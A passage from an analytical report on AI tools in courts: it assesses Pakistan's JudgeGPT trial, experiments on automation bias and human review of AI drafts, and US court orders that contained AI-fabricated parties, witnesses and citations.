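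This estimate excludes the generic and control groups, because the statistics end in December 2024 and these judges started two months later. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* concludes that most of the gains disappear without training. This is true of how much judges use the tool, but nobody has tested whether it is true of how many cases they resolve. The estimate also can't separate the tool's effect from the course's, since the first wave received both.

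The lottery also only partly protects the district comparison from bias, because it decided which volunteers joined the first wave but not how many judges in each district volunteered. Suppose two districts have 40 judges each, and 20 volunteer in one but only four in the other. If half the volunteers in each join the first wave, exposure is 0.25 in the first district and 0.05 in the second. That difference comes entirely from how many judges volunteered. A district with many volunteers may also have an energetic chief judge who is clearing the backlog in other ways. It would be safer to compare districts with similar shares of volunteers, to isolate the differences in exposure that the lottery created.

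Mehmood and colleagues answer that exposure showed no significant relationship with earlier caseloads, numbers of judges or vacancies. This is reassuring, but even a modest tendency for larger districts to have higher exposure could inflate the result. 2024 was an unusual year, in which Pakistan's district courts closed 4.96 million cases, up from 3.30 million in 2023. The method allows for the national trend by subtracting the same number of cases from every district. If two districts that closed 60,000 and 6,000 cases both grew by 50%, they would gain 30,000 and 3,000. After the same subtraction, the larger district would look much more productive, although both grew at the same rate.

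Exposure is a share of judges, so it should not exceed 1, but the summary statistics list an average of 1.68 and a maximum of 48. This may be a mistake in the table. If the regression used these values, a few districts could largely determine the estimate. When the researchers left out each region in turn, the effect on resolved cases stayed positive.

### A third more cases per judge

The 6.3% increase sounds modest because it is spread over a whole district. If a fifth of the judges produced all of it, each would have resolved about 32% more cases. Mehmood and colleagues assume a similar increase of 33% in their cost calculation, from 115 to 153.5 cases a month for an average judge, or 462 more a year.

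The records of JudgeGPT's use make such a large effect hard to believe. From March to August 2024, when only the first wave of judges had access, they held about 60 conversations each, with roughly three prompts per conversation. Use was falling by August. Even if each judge had reached 120 conversations by December, each conversation would have had to save enough time for almost four additional cases. That is nearly six hours, assuming 115 cases a month and 2,000 working hours a year.

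One possible explanation is that an additional case takes far less time than the average one, since many cases end quickly, for example when a claimant withdraws. The course may also have led judges to use other AI tools more or organise their work better. The judges did not report working longer hours. But part of the estimated effect may come from differences between districts that have nothing to do with JudgeGPT.

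An alternative calculation strengthens that suspicion. It uses the logarithm of the number of first-wave judges instead of their share, and controls separately for the size of the bench. With all the control variables included, the effect is positive but no longer significant at the 5% level. Taken literally, the estimate implies that doubling the number of first-wave judges would add about 15,000 cases a year, half an average district's total, which a chatbot is unlikely to achieve.

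The reported return of $38.50 per dollar spent on JudgeGPT depends on the 33% gain. With that gain, 7.5 judges using JudgeGPT could do the work of ten without it, which the researchers round up to eight. If the gain were 10%, the court would need 9.1 judges, which rounds up to ten, and there would be no saving. The researchers leave out the cost of developing and maintaining the tool, and they describe the result as a benchmark for capacity rather than money that courts have saved.

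Still, the tool and course together quite plausibly saved judges time. The trial is much better evidence of this than a court's report on its own software, but the size of the effect is less certain than the published margins of error suggest.

### What judges asked for

The researchers had an LLM sort the conversations of 805 judges by task. The table lists the six most common tasks, the average share of a judge's conversations that involved each one, and what it would take to find an error in the assistant's answer.

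| Task | Average share | How a judge could find an error |
|---|---|---|
| Answering general legal questions | 40% | Look up the rule |
| Improving text the judge supplied | 17% | Compare it with the original |
| Writing new text | 15% | Check each statement against the file and the law |
| Finding statutes and rulings | 12% | Open and read them |
| Suggesting a decision | 8% | Work through the case independently |
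| Summarising or answering questions about a supplied document | 4% | Reread the document |

Compared with generic training, targeted training increased the share of requests to improve or summarise text and reduced the share of open legal questions. The targeted course had taught judges that AI was especially likely to hallucinate when answering open questions. The change is sensible because a judge who asks for better grammar in her own order knows what she meant to say, and software can highlight every altered word. But a judge who asks whether a plaintiff must appear in person to file a family suit, as one did, may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer.

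Editing and summarising have their own risks, however. An edit that replaces "may" with "must" can turn a power into a duty, and a summary can leave out a payment or an alibi.

Targeted training increased use about fourfold, so it may have exposed judges to more wrong answers overall while making each prompt safer on average. Suppose a judge with generic training sends 50 prompts, half of them open legal questions, which are the riskier kind, and a judge with targeted training sends 200, 35% of them open legal questions. The first judge asks 25 risky questions and the second asks 70.

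In about 18% of conversations, judges handed over a substantial part of their own work, such as choosing the outcome or writing the reasoning, with little guidance. One judge described a dispute between two brothers over their late father's business and asked "what should be the fate of case?" Under the Shenzhen guidelines, software should intercept such requests. The instructions that Mehmood and colleagues published for JudgeGPT do not prohibit them.

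Targeted training seems to have encouraged judges to decide first and then use JudgeGPT to carry out the decision. Mehmood and colleagues see this as a way to preserve the judge's control, and it does reduce the risk that she simply adopts the machine's conclusion. But Liu and Li warned about the same sequence in Shenzhen, where the machine supplies good reasons for a decision that may be wrong.

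### Whether quality suffered

Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) describes the result as "no obvious drop in the quality of judgments". The next table gives the main estimates for the tool with targeted training. The 95% ranges are calculated from the published standard errors. The first two rows apply to a district at median exposure. The other rows compare the control group with judges who used the tool.

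| Outcome | Estimated change | 95% range | Average for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases resolved per year | +1,848 | +1,612 to +2,083 | 29,201 |
| Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases | −0.17 | −0.36 to +0.02 | 19.4 |
| Later judgments that an LLM preferred to earlier ones | +17 points | 0 to +34 points | 42% |
| References to statutes and precedents per judgment | −2.9 | −8.9 to +3.1 | 7.4 |
| Text that a detector classed as AI-generated | +9 points | 0 to +17 points | 15% |

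The fall in appeals is less than 1% of the average rate and could easily be due to chance. The lack of a noticeable rise is more useful, because more losing parties would probably have appealed if judges had resolved the additional cases carelessly.

But the appeal rate is a crude measure of quality. Suppose JudgeGPT introduced a serious legal error into 1% of the judgments by first-wave judges. In a district where these judges handle a fifth of the work, that would be two such judgments per 1,000, or about 58 a year in an average district. If one in ten of them led to an appeal, the appeal rate would rise by 0.2 per 1,000, which is about the estimate's margin of error, so the trial could miss the increase.

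Some errors may never lead to an appeal. Suppose JudgeGPT had wrongly answered that a plaintiff must file a family suit in person, and the judge had dismissed the suit for that reason. The plaintiff might file again rather than appeal. The wrong dismissal would then count as a resolved case with no appeal, which would improve both figures.

Reversal rates would miss such errors too. Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet measure reversals or appeals to Pakistan's High Courts, because these may take several years. The appeals they count stay within the district courts, where a different judge hears them.

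To get an earlier indication of quality, the researchers had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, compare judgments that the same judge had written before and after the course. It rated the later one better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with targeted training and 42% for the control group. The difference is only marginally significant. The sample was also limited to 259 judges, who had submitted their judgments as part of the course and may have chosen ones they were proud of.

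To check the model's ratings, two Pakistani lawyers read 90 pairs of judgments without knowing which in each pair was older. Excluding ties, they agreed with GPT-5-mini's ratings 70.6% of the time and with each other 73%. This is decent evidence that the model's ratings reflect what lawyers consider a well-written judgment. But the lawyers received only the texts, so they could not check the facts against the case file. A judgment that clearly explains the wrong rule could be rated higher, especially if the reader does not look up the rule. The model's ratings may also favour the style of text written with the help of another OpenAI model.

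The number of references per judgment is the measure closest to legal content, but the estimate is too imprecise to be reassuring. The number fell by an estimated two to three, from about seven, but the range around that estimate includes both a much larger fall and an increase. Fewer references could mean more concise reasoning or weaker support. The count also doesn't show whether the cited rules exist, apply to the case or are still in force.

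### Training as a safeguard

Pakistan's Supreme Court has told judges to verify AI-generated references. According to Nukta's *Use of AI in courts*, the court recommended a "trust-but-verify" approach and named automation bias as a danger. It also mentioned a study in which GPT-4 hallucinated in 58% of its legal answers. That figure doesn't directly apply to JudgeGPT, which searches a database of rulings before answering, but it explains why the court wanted judges to check the references.

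The targeted course taught judges how to check JudgeGPT's answers, but it is unknown whether they did so afterwards. The usage records that Mehmood and colleagues describe contain logins and conversations, but not how often judges opened the footnotes. The LLM that sorted the conversations was given only the judges' prompts, not JudgeGPT's answers. The analysis therefore does not show how many answers were wrong or how many wrong answers the judges accepted, so the trial does not measure automation bias.

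The trial also does not show that untrained judges write worse judgments with the tool, although the ethics appendix warns that AI access alone may reduce quality compared with no AI. In the comparison of judgments, the estimate for the generic training group is positive and larger than the one for targeted training, but it is so imprecise that it could easily be due to chance. The case for the course therefore rests on what judges asked for, which is a good reason to offer it but not to assume that trained judges catch errors.

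The researchers could use data they already have to estimate how often judges catch the tool's mistakes in real cases. JudgeGPT's database stores the conversations, and the judges submitted about 4,000 judgments. Lawyers could look for conversations about those cases, mark the wrong answers and check whether the same errors appear in the judgments. The share of errors that do not appear would give a rough catch rate. Comparing the two training groups would then show whether six evening lectures made judges better at finding the tool's mistakes.

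## Experiments on whether people notice errors in machine assistance

The trial in Pakistan could not show how often judges accepted wrong answers, because nobody had checked which answers were wrong. Researchers can avoid this problem in an experiment by giving participants material with known errors. But most experiments on legal work have measured other things, such as speed, trust or willingness to follow a recommendation.

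### Law students reading complaints

In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) gave 206 students from nine American law schools three complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. The students answered multiple-choice questions about each complaint, rated whether the plaintiff should win and explained their rating. One randomly chosen group worked without AI. The others saw a one-sentence AI summary, AI highlighting of the text, or both. The highlighting marked the words that had most influenced the model's summary.

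Students with highlighting alone took about 16 minutes on average, 30% less than the 22 minutes for those without AI. Summaries alone saved no time. Students with both aids seemed slower than those with highlighting alone, but the evidence for this is weaker.

Neither aid changed how well students found information in the text. All four groups answered between 85% and 88% of the questions correctly. The aids also did not affect how students rated the plaintiff's case, how much they wrote or whether they scrolled to the end of the complaint. It is unclear why highlighting saved time, since it did not help students even on questions whose answers it had highlighted.

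The study did not test whether students notice errors, because it used only good summaries. Two attorneys had rated the model's summaries of 100 complaints, and the three used in the experiment came from the 58 that both considered ready to publish. Using some of the other 42 would have come closer to the situation of a judge given a flawed draft.

The finding that accuracy stayed the same is also imprecise, because the test could rule out only differences of more than half a standard deviation, or about seven percentage points. About 13% of answers were wrong, so the test might have missed a six-point rise in the error rate, which would mean nearly 50% more errors.

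The students had no time limit and could usually tell when they had found the right passage, whereas a judge reading a draft gets no such signal when a fact is missing. Nielsen and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which law students and judges behaved differently on legal tasks.

An earlier test by Milda Norkute, one of the same researchers, is closer to human review. Two attorneys checked AI summaries of complaints for correctness and style as part of their job. Highlighting cut their average time from 148 to 83 seconds per complaint, and they said it made them trust the summaries more. Nobody graded the quality of their checks, so the attorneys may have found the relevant passages faster or checked less.

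In a later experiment, 59 law students completed four drafting tasks with or without an LLM. Nielsen and colleagues report that the LLM made the students faster, sometimes much faster, but had little or no effect on the quality of their work. However, grades for finished work don't show whether an error is absent because a student caught it or because the LLM never made it.

### Advice that confirms what people expect

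Researchers in public administration have studied whether officials trust machines more than they trust people. In experiments published in 2023, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked people in the Netherlands to assess teachers with the help of a prediction that contradicted other evidence. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. The two groups followed it about equally often, which the researchers interpreted as no evidence of automation bias.

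This conclusion depends on a narrow definition of automation bias. If 40% of each group had followed the prediction, the experiment would have found no automation bias, even though those participants had disregarded the contradicting evidence. If a judge accepts a machine's mistake, it makes little difference to the defendant whether the judge would have believed a clerk's mistake just as readily.

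In a second experiment, the researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The researchers call this selective adherence, meaning that people follow advice when it fits a stereotype. It occurred with both human and algorithmic advice.

A repeat of the experiment with Dutch civil servants did not find selective adherence. They took part soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The scandal may have made them more careful, so the result does not show that officials are generally immune to this bias.

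Selective adherence would make human review less reliable for some defendants than for others. Suppose an LLM invents previous convictions for 100 defendants from a stereotyped minority and 100 other defendants. If judges catch 45 of the errors in the first group and 75 in the second, they catch 60% overall. Although the software made the same number of errors in each group, 55 defendants from the minority are left with a false criminal record, compared with 25 of the others.

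In the experiment reported in *‘Just like I thought’*, Dutch police officers used a realistic mock system for predictive policing. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition, and adding an explanation had no effect on trust. Such officers may well reject a recommendation that looks wrong to them, but they are unlikely to catch one that repeats their own mistake. Liu and Li raised the same concern about judges in Shenzhen, where the LLM writes reasons for a decision the judge has already made.

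### Risk scores in American courts

In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on AI advice in criminal justice, focusing on risk assessment tools. These tools estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another offence, and most use fairly simple statistics rather than modern machine learning. The review is not systematic, and most of its evidence comes from the United States.

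In one laboratory study, participants changed their prediction after seeing algorithmic advice in only 7% of cases. The strongest field evidence comes from a randomised trial of 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. Judges saw the recommendation of a tool called the Public Safety Assessment in some cases but not in others, and they followed it 70% of the time when they saw it. Their error rates for reoffending did not differ significantly between cases with and without the recommendation.

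Virginia introduced risk scores in sentencing to keep more low-risk offenders out of prison. The overall incarceration rate did not fall, partly because judges often departed from the recommendations. They were more lenient than the tool towards young defendants and harsher towards Black defendants. This could be a real-world case of selective adherence, although the judges may have known things about the defendants that the tool did not include. The effect of the scores declined over time, whereas growing automation bias would have increased it.

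Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest over-reliance on these tools. This is a fair reading of the research on risk scores, and it counts against the idea that judges follow any score they are shown. But they deliberately left out research on document generation, where there are good reasons to expect different results.

One reason is that a judge usually has her own view on whether to release a defendant and can overrule a risk score in a moment. But a draft judgment contains dozens of statements on which she has no view until she reads the case file, and rejecting the draft could mean an hour of writing.

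Errors in a risk score are also hard to define. If a tool gives 100 defendants a 20% risk of reoffending and 20 of them reoffend, it was not wrong about those 20. The Wisconsin trial could therefore compare overall results, but not count how many wrong scores the judges caught. In the Keller case, the phone was worth 480 euros, not 650, so an experiment could determine exactly who noticed the error.

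The 70% figure is equally hard to interpret. The recommendation changed very little if the judges would have made the same decision without seeing it in 68% of cases, but a lot if they would have done so in only 50%.

Averages can also hide large differences between judges. In a study of 62 judges, some made better decisions than the algorithm when they overruled it. Judges who did worse tended to jail defendants with an address in another state, which is a poor predictor of misconduct. Similarly, a court's average rate of catching errors could include reviewers who improve drafts and others who make them worse.

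### No test with serving officials

The most informative experiment would have judges, prosecutors or police officers review AI drafts containing known errors. We found no such experiment with serving officials from 2025 or 2026, though one may exist.

In the most relevant experiments, physicians missed most of the errors planted in patient messages, while people who knew to look for errors in Chinese criminal judgments found nearly all of them. Officials who sign drafts to get through their caseload are probably more like the physicians.

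Interviews suggest that these experiments should include misleading summaries and inaccurate interpretations. American public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said these are harder to spot than obviously false citations. One gave the example of asking a legal research tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The tool might describe a split among the courts and cite a real case that does not say what the tool claims.

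Liu and colleagues tested models on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. Researchers could use the same excerpts to test whether judges and their clerks notice errors, although the excerpts cover only errors in citations, not facts missing from a case file.

### Measures that might help reviewers

Courts can try several measures to make human review more effective. The table shows how little of the evidence concerns the catch rate.

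| Measure | What studies found | Effect on errors caught in legal drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding before seeing the output | People over-relied less on a machine's recommendation | Not measured |
| Giving reasons or pausing before a decision | Irrelevant feelings influenced Chinese judges less | Not measured |
| Highlighting | Students worked 30% faster; two attorneys reviewed summaries 44% faster | Not measured |
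| Explanations | Dutch police officers' trust did not change | Not measured |

Having people decide before they see the machine's answer has the best support, because it reduced over-reliance rather than just changing speed or trust. It works best for a single question, such as the length of a prison sentence. A judge can write down "four months" before the software shows its figure, but she can't write down every fact of the case without drafting the judgment herself. She could instead list the five most important facts first and then compare the software's draft with her list, which would also help her notice omissions.

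Some of the benefit may come from slowing down, since a compulsory pause also helped the judges in Liu's experiments. But extra time alone is not enough, because the pathologists whom Rosbach and colleagues tested gave in to wrong advice about as often without a time limit as with one.

In theory, links to sources help reviewers because they make each check faster. In Lijo's model, the share of flawed documents that get through is proportional to the average time needed to find an error. If links cut that time from 5 minutes to 2.5, the share falls from 0.85% to 0.42%, assuming that reviewers open them. Links also won't lead a judge to a fact that the draft omits, such as the returned phone.

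Warnings seem more likely to work if they are specific. A message that the file contains two prices for the phone shows the judge where to look, while a banner about AI making mistakes does not, and it also appears above every correct draft. Encountering errors may also lead people to check more. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), a survey of 380 law students in India, those who had come across fabricated citations reported checking more often. But students may overstate how much they check, and those who check more may simply find more fabrications.

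Software could also show its confidence in each passage so that reviewers can concentrate on the doubtful ones. This works only if confidence is lower where there are errors. The same study tested models on Indian law and found that their rate of highly confident errors peaked at 31.7%, and that they had particular trouble with recent changes to statutes. A reviewer who relied on stated confidence would skip passages in which the model confidently applied the old law.

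Courts could plant errors to improve review as well as to study it. A court could insert two known errors a week into drafts, record whether reviewers find them, and remove any they miss before the documents go out. After a year it would have about 100 results. If reviewers had caught 70, the court could estimate their catch rate for such errors to within about nine percentage points. Reviewers might also stay more alert if they knew some drafts contained planted errors. The main danger is that a planted error could end up in a real judgment, so the software would have to prevent signing until the correct text was restored. It is unclear whether any court has tried this.

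### When deferring to the software is reasonable

Sceptics object that much of what researchers call automation bias is sensible behaviour. If a tool is usually right, a person who checks everything wastes time and may replace correct answers with wrong ones. Laboratory evidence supports this. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment in which participants with algorithmic advice predicted reoffending more accurately than those without it but less accurately than the algorithm alone, so on average they would have done better to copy its predictions.

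Suppose a judge and a program answer the same 1,000 legal questions. The program gets 95% right and the judge 90%, their errors are independent, and they give the same answer whenever both are wrong. Both are right on 855 questions, only the program on 95, only the judge on 45, and neither on 5.

| What the judge does | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Always keeps her own answer | 100 |
| Always adopts the program's answer | 50 |
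| Looks into the 140 disagreements and settles 90% of them correctly | 19 |

Always deferring is better than never deferring because it halves the judge's mistakes. Yet an experiment that showed her only the program's 50 errors would give her a catch rate of zero under this policy. The third policy is much better still, and she has to investigate only the 140 of 1,000 questions on which she and the program disagree. To find those questions, she needs to reach her own answer before she sees the program's.

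The benefit also depends on the judge and the program making independent errors. If the judge works from the same extracted facts as the program, they will tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose both are wrong on 40 questions rather than 5, while their individual accuracy stays the same. They now disagree on only 70 questions, and the third policy leaves 47 wrong answers, only three fewer than the 50 from copying the program. A judge who reads the original police form is therefore a better check than one who rereads the program's summary of it.

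It also matters which task the 95% refers to. In a Chinese criminal judgment, deferring may be reasonable for the charge but not for the fine, which models get wrong much more often. According to Williams, American ethics guidance for lawyers similarly ties the amount of checking to the specific task, and lets them verify less when earlier testing gives them good reason to rely on a tool.

Courts made mistakes long before they had software. A 1975 study cited in the review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that judges said they considered many factors when setting bail, but seemed to follow the prosecutor's recommendation almost exclusively. In more recent research on bail, at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Clerks make mistakes too, such as misreading files and overlooking precedents.

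Judges, however, have long experience of checking other people's work. In *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, Solovey, Flanagan and Chen held focus groups with 12 British judges, including five Supreme Court justices. One said that an assistant may prepare a case analysis or a timeline, but the judge then reads the cases and documents before writing. This is good practice in courts with few cases and plenty of time for each, but judges with 744 cases a year don't work this way. A judge can also learn over the years which clerk is careless with dates, but a software update can change a program's weaknesses overnight.

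People make mistakes too, which is a good reason not to demand perfection from software. But whether AI drafts are as safe as clerks' drafts depends on how many errors each contains, how serious they are and how many the judge catches.

### How to compare the two fairly

A fair experiment would randomly assign serving judges to write a judgment from the case file, review a clerk's draft or review an AI draft. All three groups would get the same files and the same realistic time limit. Experts would count the errors in the finished judgments, including any the judges added, and grade them by severity. The first group would provide a baseline, since judges who write everything themselves also make mistakes.

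The judges who review drafts should not know who wrote them. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) describes experiments with German theses in which evaluators preferred texts labelled as human to identical texts labelled as AI-generated, even when the labels were wrong. A judge who knows that AI wrote a draft might check it more strictly if she dislikes AI, or less strictly if she trusts it. Researchers could measure this effect separately by giving the same draft to two further groups, labelled "clerk" for one and "software" for the other.

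The drafts used in an experiment should contain errors that clerks and models actually make. Planted errors are easier to count, but many are cruder than real ones. A typical AI error might be a fluent but wrong account of a precedent, while a clerk's might be a date copied from the previous case. The experiment also has to include omissions, such as failing to mention that a phone was returned.

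Researchers need to measure both how often each reviewer corrects wrong statements and how often she leaves correct ones alone. Suppose a draft judgment contains 1,000 statements, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer who corrects 45 of the errors but makes 95 correct statements wrong has caught 90% of the errors, yet she leaves the judgment with 100, twice as many as before. The share of drafts that judges accept unchanged can't replace these two measures because, as Williams points out, a high acceptance rate can mean either a reliable tool or a lenient reviewer.

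The hardest choice is how many drafts should contain errors. If one draft in 20 contained an error, a realistic rate, 100 judges who each reviewed 20 drafts would see only 100 errors in total. With those errors split evenly between two groups, the catch rates would have to differ by about 20 percentage points before researchers could rule out chance. If half the drafts contained errors, the judges would see 1,000, and a difference of about 6 points would be enough. But they would soon notice that something was wrong and check more carefully than they do at work. One compromise is to run a large experiment with many errors to compare different kinds of draft, and a smaller one with few errors to measure how far the catch rate falls when judges expect the draft to be right.

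## Court orders and government filings that contained invented material

Real cases show how errors get past reviewers and what happens afterwards, but not how often officials miss them, which an experiment could measure. The best-documented example comes from Mississippi, where a federal judge's 2025 order referred to people, quotations and events that appear nowhere in the case file. Letters, press reports and an appeal ruling trace these errors over 15 months.

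### Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch

In April 2025, Mississippi passed House Bill 1193, which restricts diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes, training and course content in public schools and colleges. Educators, students and parents sued to stop it. On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate granted a temporary restraining order, which blocks a law until the court can examine the case more fully.

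*5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) lists the errors that the appeal court later described. The order named 11 people and organisations as plaintiffs, though they had never been parties to the case, and two officials as defendants, though nobody had sued them in those roles. It attributed to the law four phrases that are not in its text, including "critical race theory". It claimed without evidence that three colleges had already cancelled DEI programmes because of the law. It also cited declarations (written witness statements) from four people who do not appear in the record.

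The invented evidence was more serious than a false citation would have been, because an invented witness changes what the court believes has happened. A court considering a restraining order must decide whether the plaintiffs face harm before the trial, and three cancelled programmes would be good evidence of harm. A nonexistent precedent misstates the law, which the other side's lawyers also know.

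The state's lawyers reported the errors on 22 July, and the plaintiffs' lawyers did not object to a correction. The next day, Wingate replaced the order with a new version backdated to 20 July. He also removed the original from the docket, the court's public register of filings. The new version still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, supposedly a 1974 ruling by a federal appeal court. On 28 July, Vance and Bose (2025) wrote in *AI ruling?*, published by Mississippi Today, that the case either did not exist or had the wrong citation. Two days later, *Federal Judge's Order "Lists Incorrect Parties," Includes "Wrong Quotes" and Nonexistent Cases* (2025), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, noted that there appeared to be no case with that name or citation.

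The state asked Wingate to put the original order back on the docket and explain the errors. He refused on 1 August, writing that "no further explanation is warranted," according to ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*. He called the errors clerical. Later that month, he issued a preliminary injunction, which blocked the law until a final ruling. Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026) quotes a passage of the appeal ruling which shows that the injunction incorporated the replacement order by reference. The nonexistent case therefore became part of the injunction too.

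Wingate explained himself only after Senator Chuck Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to him in October. In a letter to the federal courts' Administrative Office, Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to summarise public documents in the case. He said an early draft had then gone onto the docket without his chambers' usual review, and that he had removed it so that nobody would cite it in future cases. He added that by "clerical" he had meant a failure to confirm information rather than an error in legal reasoning.

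The state appealed the injunction to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi. The nonexistent case came up at the hearing on 31 August 2026. On 22 October, the court cancelled the injunction and ordered the district's chief judge to reassign the case to another judge. It did not decide whether the law is constitutional. The law would take effect seven days after the deadline for requesting a rehearing, or after the court refused one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026).

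### Why the checks failed

Many people had a chance to catch these errors.

| Possible check | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The law clerk | Before 20 July 2025 | Did not confirm Perplexity's output |
| Colleagues in chambers, with citation software | Before 20 July | Never received the draft, according to Wingate |
| The judge | 20 July | His letter leaves open whether he read the order |
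| The state's lawyers | 22 July | Found many errors, but the order was already in force |
| The judge and his staff | 23 July | Removed most of the invented material but kept *Cousins* |
| Reporters | 28 July | Questioned *Cousins*, but the court left it in |
| The judge and his staff | August | Built the injunction on the replacement order |
| The Senate inquiry | October | Obtained an explanation that did not mention *Cousins* |
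| The appeal hearing | 31 August 2026 | Exposed *Cousins*, 13 months after the reporters had |

Wingate's explanation is plausible for the first order but does not account for the second. His staff knew the first order contained invented material when they prepared the replacement, so they had good reason to check every line. Either they skipped the review again, or the review missed a case that anyone with a legal database could have looked up.

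The people who dealt with the order after 22 July seem to have worked from the list of known errors instead of rereading the whole document. Grassley's (2025) letter to Wingate listed the false parties, misquotations, unsupported facts and missing declarations, but not the nonexistent case. The errors in Robinson's account total 23 if the three cancelled programmes are counted as one false claim. The correction removed 22 of them (96%), but the remaining error ended up in an injunction that blocked a state law for about 14 months.

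An error in an AI draft is a reason to suspect others, because the same process produced the rest of the text. Discarding the draft and writing a new order from the case file would have been safer.

If two people check a draft separately, a court can estimate how many errors both have missed:

estimated total errors = errors the first reviewer found × errors the second found ÷ errors both found

Suppose one reviewer finds 20 errors and another finds 15, of which 12 are the same. The second reviewer has found 12 of the first one's 20, or 60%. If the second reviewer also found 60% of all the errors, the draft contains 25. The reviewers have found 23 different errors between them, so about two remain. The true number is probably higher, because both reviewers tend to miss the same difficult errors. A judge could still use a rough estimate to decide whether to correct a draft or start again.

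Wingate's new rules require a second law clerk to review every draft independently. Staff must also print each cited case from Westlaw, a commercial legal database, and attach it to the final draft. The printing rule is a good one because staff can't print an invented case from Westlaw, and it works even if the judge doesn't know that someone used AI. However, it would not have caught the four invented witnesses unless the clerk also had to attach the page of the case file that supports each factual claim.

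Removing the original order made the errors harder to investigate. Judge Jerry Smith, who wrote the appeal ruling, said the court was "lucky" that the state had attached a copy to a later motion. Wingate's worry that people might cite the flawed order was reasonable, particularly when those people had no lawyer. But he could have left it on the docket with "withdrawn" on every page, and the replacement contained a nonexistent case that people could also cite.

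### Whether a decision survives its errors

On 30 June 2025, three weeks before Wingate's order, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued a flawed opinion refusing to dismiss a lawsuit. In that case, investors accuse directors and officers of the drug company CorMedix of misleading them. In a letter to Neals, Grassley (2025) listed the errors that the defendants' lawyers had reported. The opinion attributed statements to the defendants that they said they had never made, included quotations that do not appear in the rulings it cited, and misstated how other cases had ended.

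Neals withdrew the opinion. In late August he issued a corrected one that again refused to dismiss the case, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*. Neals explained in a letter to the Administrative Office that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for the research. This broke the rules of both the judge's chambers and the law school. FedScoop reports that the ban in chambers had been verbal and that Neals has now put it in writing. A written ban is clearer, but the intern had already ignored the law school's strict policy. Neals also introduced several levels of review, which are more likely to help because they don't depend on everyone obeying the ban.

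In Georgia, an assistant district attorney filed a brief opposing a new trial for Hannah Payne, who is serving a life sentence for murder. The brief cited nonexistent cases and cases that did not support her argument. The prosecutor then drafted most of the court's order denying the new trial, which contained the same kinds of false citation. Judges in the United States often issue orders that one side's lawyers have drafted.

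This arrangement can give a false citation extra credibility. A judge who has seen a case in the prosecutor's brief may recognise it in the draft order and feel no need to look it up. The citation then appears in a court order, although only one person has vouched for it. The judge may not know that AI was involved. The Georgia Supreme Court therefore urged trial courts to assume, when reviewing such drafts, that a lawyer may have used AI to write them.

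The court cancelled the order on 5 May in *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (2026), in an opinion by Justice Land. The trial court must now rule again on whether Payne should get a new trial, and neither side's lawyers may draft the new order.

| Decision | What happened to it | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Mississippi restraining order, July 2025 | The same judge replaced it | Law stayed blocked |
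| Mississippi injunction, August 2025 | The appeal court cancelled it | New judge takes over |
| New Jersey opinion, June 2025 | The same judge withdrew and rewrote it | Case continues, as before |
| Georgia order refusing a new trial, September 2025 | The state supreme court cancelled it | Convictions stand; trial court must rule again |

None of these errors automatically reversed the result. The Georgia case is the clearest example of false citations being enough to cancel an order, because the supreme court gave no other reason and did not consider whether Payne deserved a new trial. In Mississippi, the appeal court also found serious legal mistakes and might well have cancelled the injunction even if every citation had been real. Among other things, Wingate had accepted the plaintiffs' claims about what the law would ban with "barely a glance" at the state's arguments, according to passages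 of the ruling in National Law Review's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026).

Smith suggested that Wingate's "AI agent" might also have caused the legal mistakes. This is speculation, because Wingate admitted using AI only for the first order.

One way to decide whether an error should cancel a decision is to delete the false material and see whether the rest still supports the result. Most false citations would be harmless by this test, because a real case can usually replace an invented one. Rob McDuff, the plaintiffs' lawyer in the Mississippi case, made a similar argument at the appeal hearing, saying "It's not as if AI told Judge Wingate to grant" the order (Vance and Bose, 2026, *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban*).

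The other test is whether the judge decided this case on its own evidence. An order that relies on four nonexistent witnesses fails this test even if the result is right. This seems the better standard for invented facts, because nobody outside the judge's chambers can tell how much they influenced the decision. One of the appeal judges raised this problem at the hearing, asking whether the court could be confident that invented citations had not swayed the result (Brewer, 2026, *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*). The first test is enough for a single false citation on an undisputed point of law.

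### Who should decide again

A judge who has to remake a decision may be inclined to reach the same result. Wingate removed the invented evidence from his order but kept its conclusion, without explaining why the conclusion still held. The appeal court saw this as a sign that he would struggle to set aside his earlier views. It reasoned that any judge would be tempted to prove himself right after such an embarrassment.

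Liu's experiments on delegated reasons partly support this concern, since a judge who announces a conclusion and then has the reasons written for him is in a similar position.

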